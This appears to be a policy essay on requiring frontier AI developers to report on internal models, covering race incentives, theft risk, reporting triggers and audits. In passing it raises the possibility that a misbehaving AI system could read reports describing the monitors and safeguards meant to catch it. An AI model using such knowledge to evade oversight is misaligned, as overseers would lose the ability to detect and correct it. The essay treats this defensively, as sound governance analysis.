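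Some advocates think transparency would slow the race. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies race because the first to automate AI research could gain a lead that others can't close, and proposes transparency about internal models to weaken that incentive. This might work if seeing a leader's progress helped others keep up, since being first would then be worth less. But it would also shrink the leader's margin, which allows the leader to take precautions in the 2013 race model. That model's formula for safety is s = gap/e, where e is the harm from losing, so halving both the gap and the harm leaves safety unchanged. To improve safety, transparency would have to reduce the harm from losing by a larger proportion than it reduced the lead.

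Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish strong test results for marketing and recruitment, while weak results may go unreported. Rivals may therefore already see the results that alarm them most. A duty to report would add the weak ones, which might make some rivals feel less hurried.

Theft is a more serious concern when a report describes security. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models are valuable targets and that competition discourages companies from protecting them well, since measures such as isolated development networks cost money and slow the work. A thief could learn from a detailed report which model to steal and how the company guards it. Delaney and colleagues would put information about staff vetting, access controls and monitoring in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. They also want companies to consider whether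 a misbehaving AI system could read their reports.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of safety information. Methods for training a model to behave well usually reveal no specific weakness, but an attacker could study the safeguards that catch bad behaviour. They recommend encrypted transfers for information about those safeguards. Encryption protects a report on its way to the regulator, but someone who breaks into the regulator's systems may still be able to read it. Officials could instead read the most sensitive parts at the company's offices, so that there would be no second copy to steal.

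The last objection is that early reporting wastes effort on models that companies soon discard. Companies abandon some training runs and use some experimental versions for only a few days. Kwon and Casper accept that duties drawn too broadly could discourage useful experiments. Charnock and colleagues add that difficult tests of AI agents need a lot of computing power and careful preparation. They did not study how much staff time reporting takes, but they expect companies to spend most of it setting up their first report.

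Delaney and colleagues limit the reporting work by covering only internal systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released. A new tool or an edited instruction would not normally bring a system into scope, and a company could reuse recent test results. A developer would not have to report a failed training run that never produced a riskier model. A notice of planned training, like the one in the 2023 federal scheme, would cover failed runs too, but it could be as short as an email.

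Charnock and colleagues warn that a company under pressure to publish may avoid looking closely at its own practices, in case it finds something embarrassing. Keeping the findings confidential would reduce that pressure. Delaney and colleagues also propose that companies explain why any recommended kind of evidence is missing, so that a company's choice not to run a test would at least be visible.

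### How developers can respond to a trigger

If a report is due only at release, a company can avoid it by using the model only internally. That alone is a weak reason to withhold a model, since few companies would give up a product's income to avoid publishing a document. It matters more for a company that already has other reasons to withhold one, such as not wanting competitors to use a model that speeds up AI research.

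The known cases do not show companies withholding models to avoid reports. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have held back Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, respectively, because of safety concerns, and Anthropic still published a system card for Mythos Preview.

A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Heim and Koessler argue that, with the same methods, less training compute generally means a less capable model, so a developer gives up more capability the larger the run it had planned. A company that planned 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stay below a threshold of 10^26 by cutting the run by about a sixth, which is about seven weeks of growth in training compute at the historical rate of fourfold a year. A company that planned 10^27 would have to cut nine-tenths of the run, or about twenty months of growth. Therefore, only developers whose plans are slightly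 above the threshold are likely to shrink their runs to avoid it.

Developers can also gain capability in ways that add little to the training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses three:

- **Running the model for longer.** A model that works through a problem in more steps, or picks the best of many attempts, can do better without further training.
- **Distillation.** A developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and gets similar ability for much less compute.
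- **Fine-tuning.** This can improve a model for a very small addition to its training compute.

SB 53 and the EU rules both count later training toward their computation thresholds, so a developer would not escape them just by moving effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Neither threshold includes the extra computation a model uses while answering questions.

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer shrinking a training run or changing its methods to avoid a report. Companies have good commercial reasons to use distillation and longer reasoning whatever the law requires. Avoidance would also be hard for outsiders to spot, because many companies no longer publish the figures that would reveal a suspicious cluster of models just under 10^26.

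A developer could also try to hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that this gets harder as models grow. If a new model needs ten times the compute of its predecessor, and the threshold is slightly above the compute used for existing models, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. SB 53 counts the total compute, so the developer would still have its duty under the law, but splitting the run could keep any one provider from noticing its full size.

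Other triggers have weaknesses too. If reports are due every quarter, a company can begin using a new model the day after it files and not have to report it for nearly three months. If reports are due after a significant change, the company can treat each small improvement as insignificant. Here too, the rules create these incentives, but no company is known to have acted on them. Combining a fixed date with a trigger for major changes limits both tactics, because a change the company dismisses as minor should still appear in the next scheduled report.

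### Telling a regulator early and the public later

Charnock and colleagues propose such a combination. A developer would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. It would publish a general account and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The reports would also cover released models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, because mistakes there could affect later models.

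If a company can't disclose everything they recommend, Charnock and colleagues would start with four subjects:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it uses for internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The second would interest rivals most. For example, a company that reported a large jump in hacking ability, even without giving scores, would show that it was further along than its public products indicated.

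Delaney and colleagues base their trigger on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument covers whether a model or an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. If the risk on any of these rises, the developer must send the regulator an updated case within 14 days. The developer also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

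Claude Mythos Preview shows how the two proposals differ. If its abilities undermined the existing safety case when internal use began on 24 February, the 14-day rule would have required a report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Under the 90-day rule, a company that had last reported on 31 December would have had to report by 31 March, one week before the announcement. Charnock and colleagues would probably count such a model as a significant change, but they don't specify how many days a company would have to report one. They suggest that future rules could use the failure of a safety case to define a significant change, which would make the two proposals similar.

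Both proposals still let the developer decide whether a change is significant or whether its own safety case has failed. A company in a hurry has a reason to decide that the answer is no, and the 14-day deadline helps only after the company has admitted the problem.

A third approach is to publish the confidential report after a fixed delay. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for information about how internal models relate to public ones, and a law could do the same for test results. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, models would improve by about 1.2 points during a 30-day delay, 3.7 during a 90-day delay, and 7.4 during a 180-day delay. The median top-ranked model has held first place for about seven weeks, so after 90 days rivals would often be reading about a model that was no longer in the lead.

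Test scores go out of date quickly, but a weakness in staff vetting or monitoring may last for years, so details of such weaknesses should stay confidential after the delay ends. The delay also leaves rivals uncertain while the information is most useful, and in the race models that uncertainty can lead them to cut precautions or abandon an agreement to go slowly.

The table compares the three designs, assuming a 90-day delay for the third:

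| | Every 90 days or at a significant change | When the safety case fails, and every quarter | Early private report, published after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic rival learns | Roughly how internal models differ from public ones | What the redacted public summary reveals | Test results that are three months old |
| A foreign state learns | The same, plus private details if it steals them | The same, plus the full safety case if it steals it | The same, or current results if it steals them early |
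| The public learns | The main uses and safeguards | Why the company considers internal use safe | More detail, but late |
| What could leak | Compute allocation and research methods | Test results and defences against insiders | Results awaiting publication |
| Who could verify it | A regulator or evaluator with access to the models | The same, using the test methods in a technical annex | The same, and later researchers if the company releases the model |

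In the first two designs, rivals can learn something from the date of a public report alone. If a company that normally publishes every three months issues a summary after five weeks, rivals will suspect that it has a new model, however much it redacts. Publishing a fixed time after each private filing would only delay that suspicion. Regulators could avoid the problem by receiving urgent reports privately and having every company publish on the same calendar dates, even when it has nothing new to report.

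Confidentiality also works better against domestic rivals than against foreign intelligence services. An American company would risk prosecution if it broke into a regulator's files, but a foreign state might see them as an obvious target. A foreign government could then learn from a private report who was ahead, even if domestic competitors did not. Storing the safety case and the annex on insider threats in separate systems would limit how much a single theft revealed. Sending copies to several agencies would increase the risk of theft.

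### Who could check the reports

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly confirm whether a company's report to a regulator is true without access to the models and the systems around them. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That deterrent depends on the truth coming out through a release, an incident or a whistleblower, so it is weakest for a model that stays inside the company and never visibly fails.

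Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how far they have automated their research, for fear that governments would intervene. They suggest that independent organisations check the companies' figures, or that companies hire outsiders to collect them using standard methods. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. METR's voluntary assessment of four companies shows that competing developers will give the same evaluator access to their internal models.

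An evaluator with access to a model can repeat the company's tests, and a cloud provider can confirm how much computing power a customer rented. It is harder to confirm that a company reported every significant change, because an evaluator who visits once a quarter sees only the models in use at the time. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep records of modifications, tests and incidents that an auditor can inspect. The auditor could then compare the date a model improved with the date the company told the regulator.
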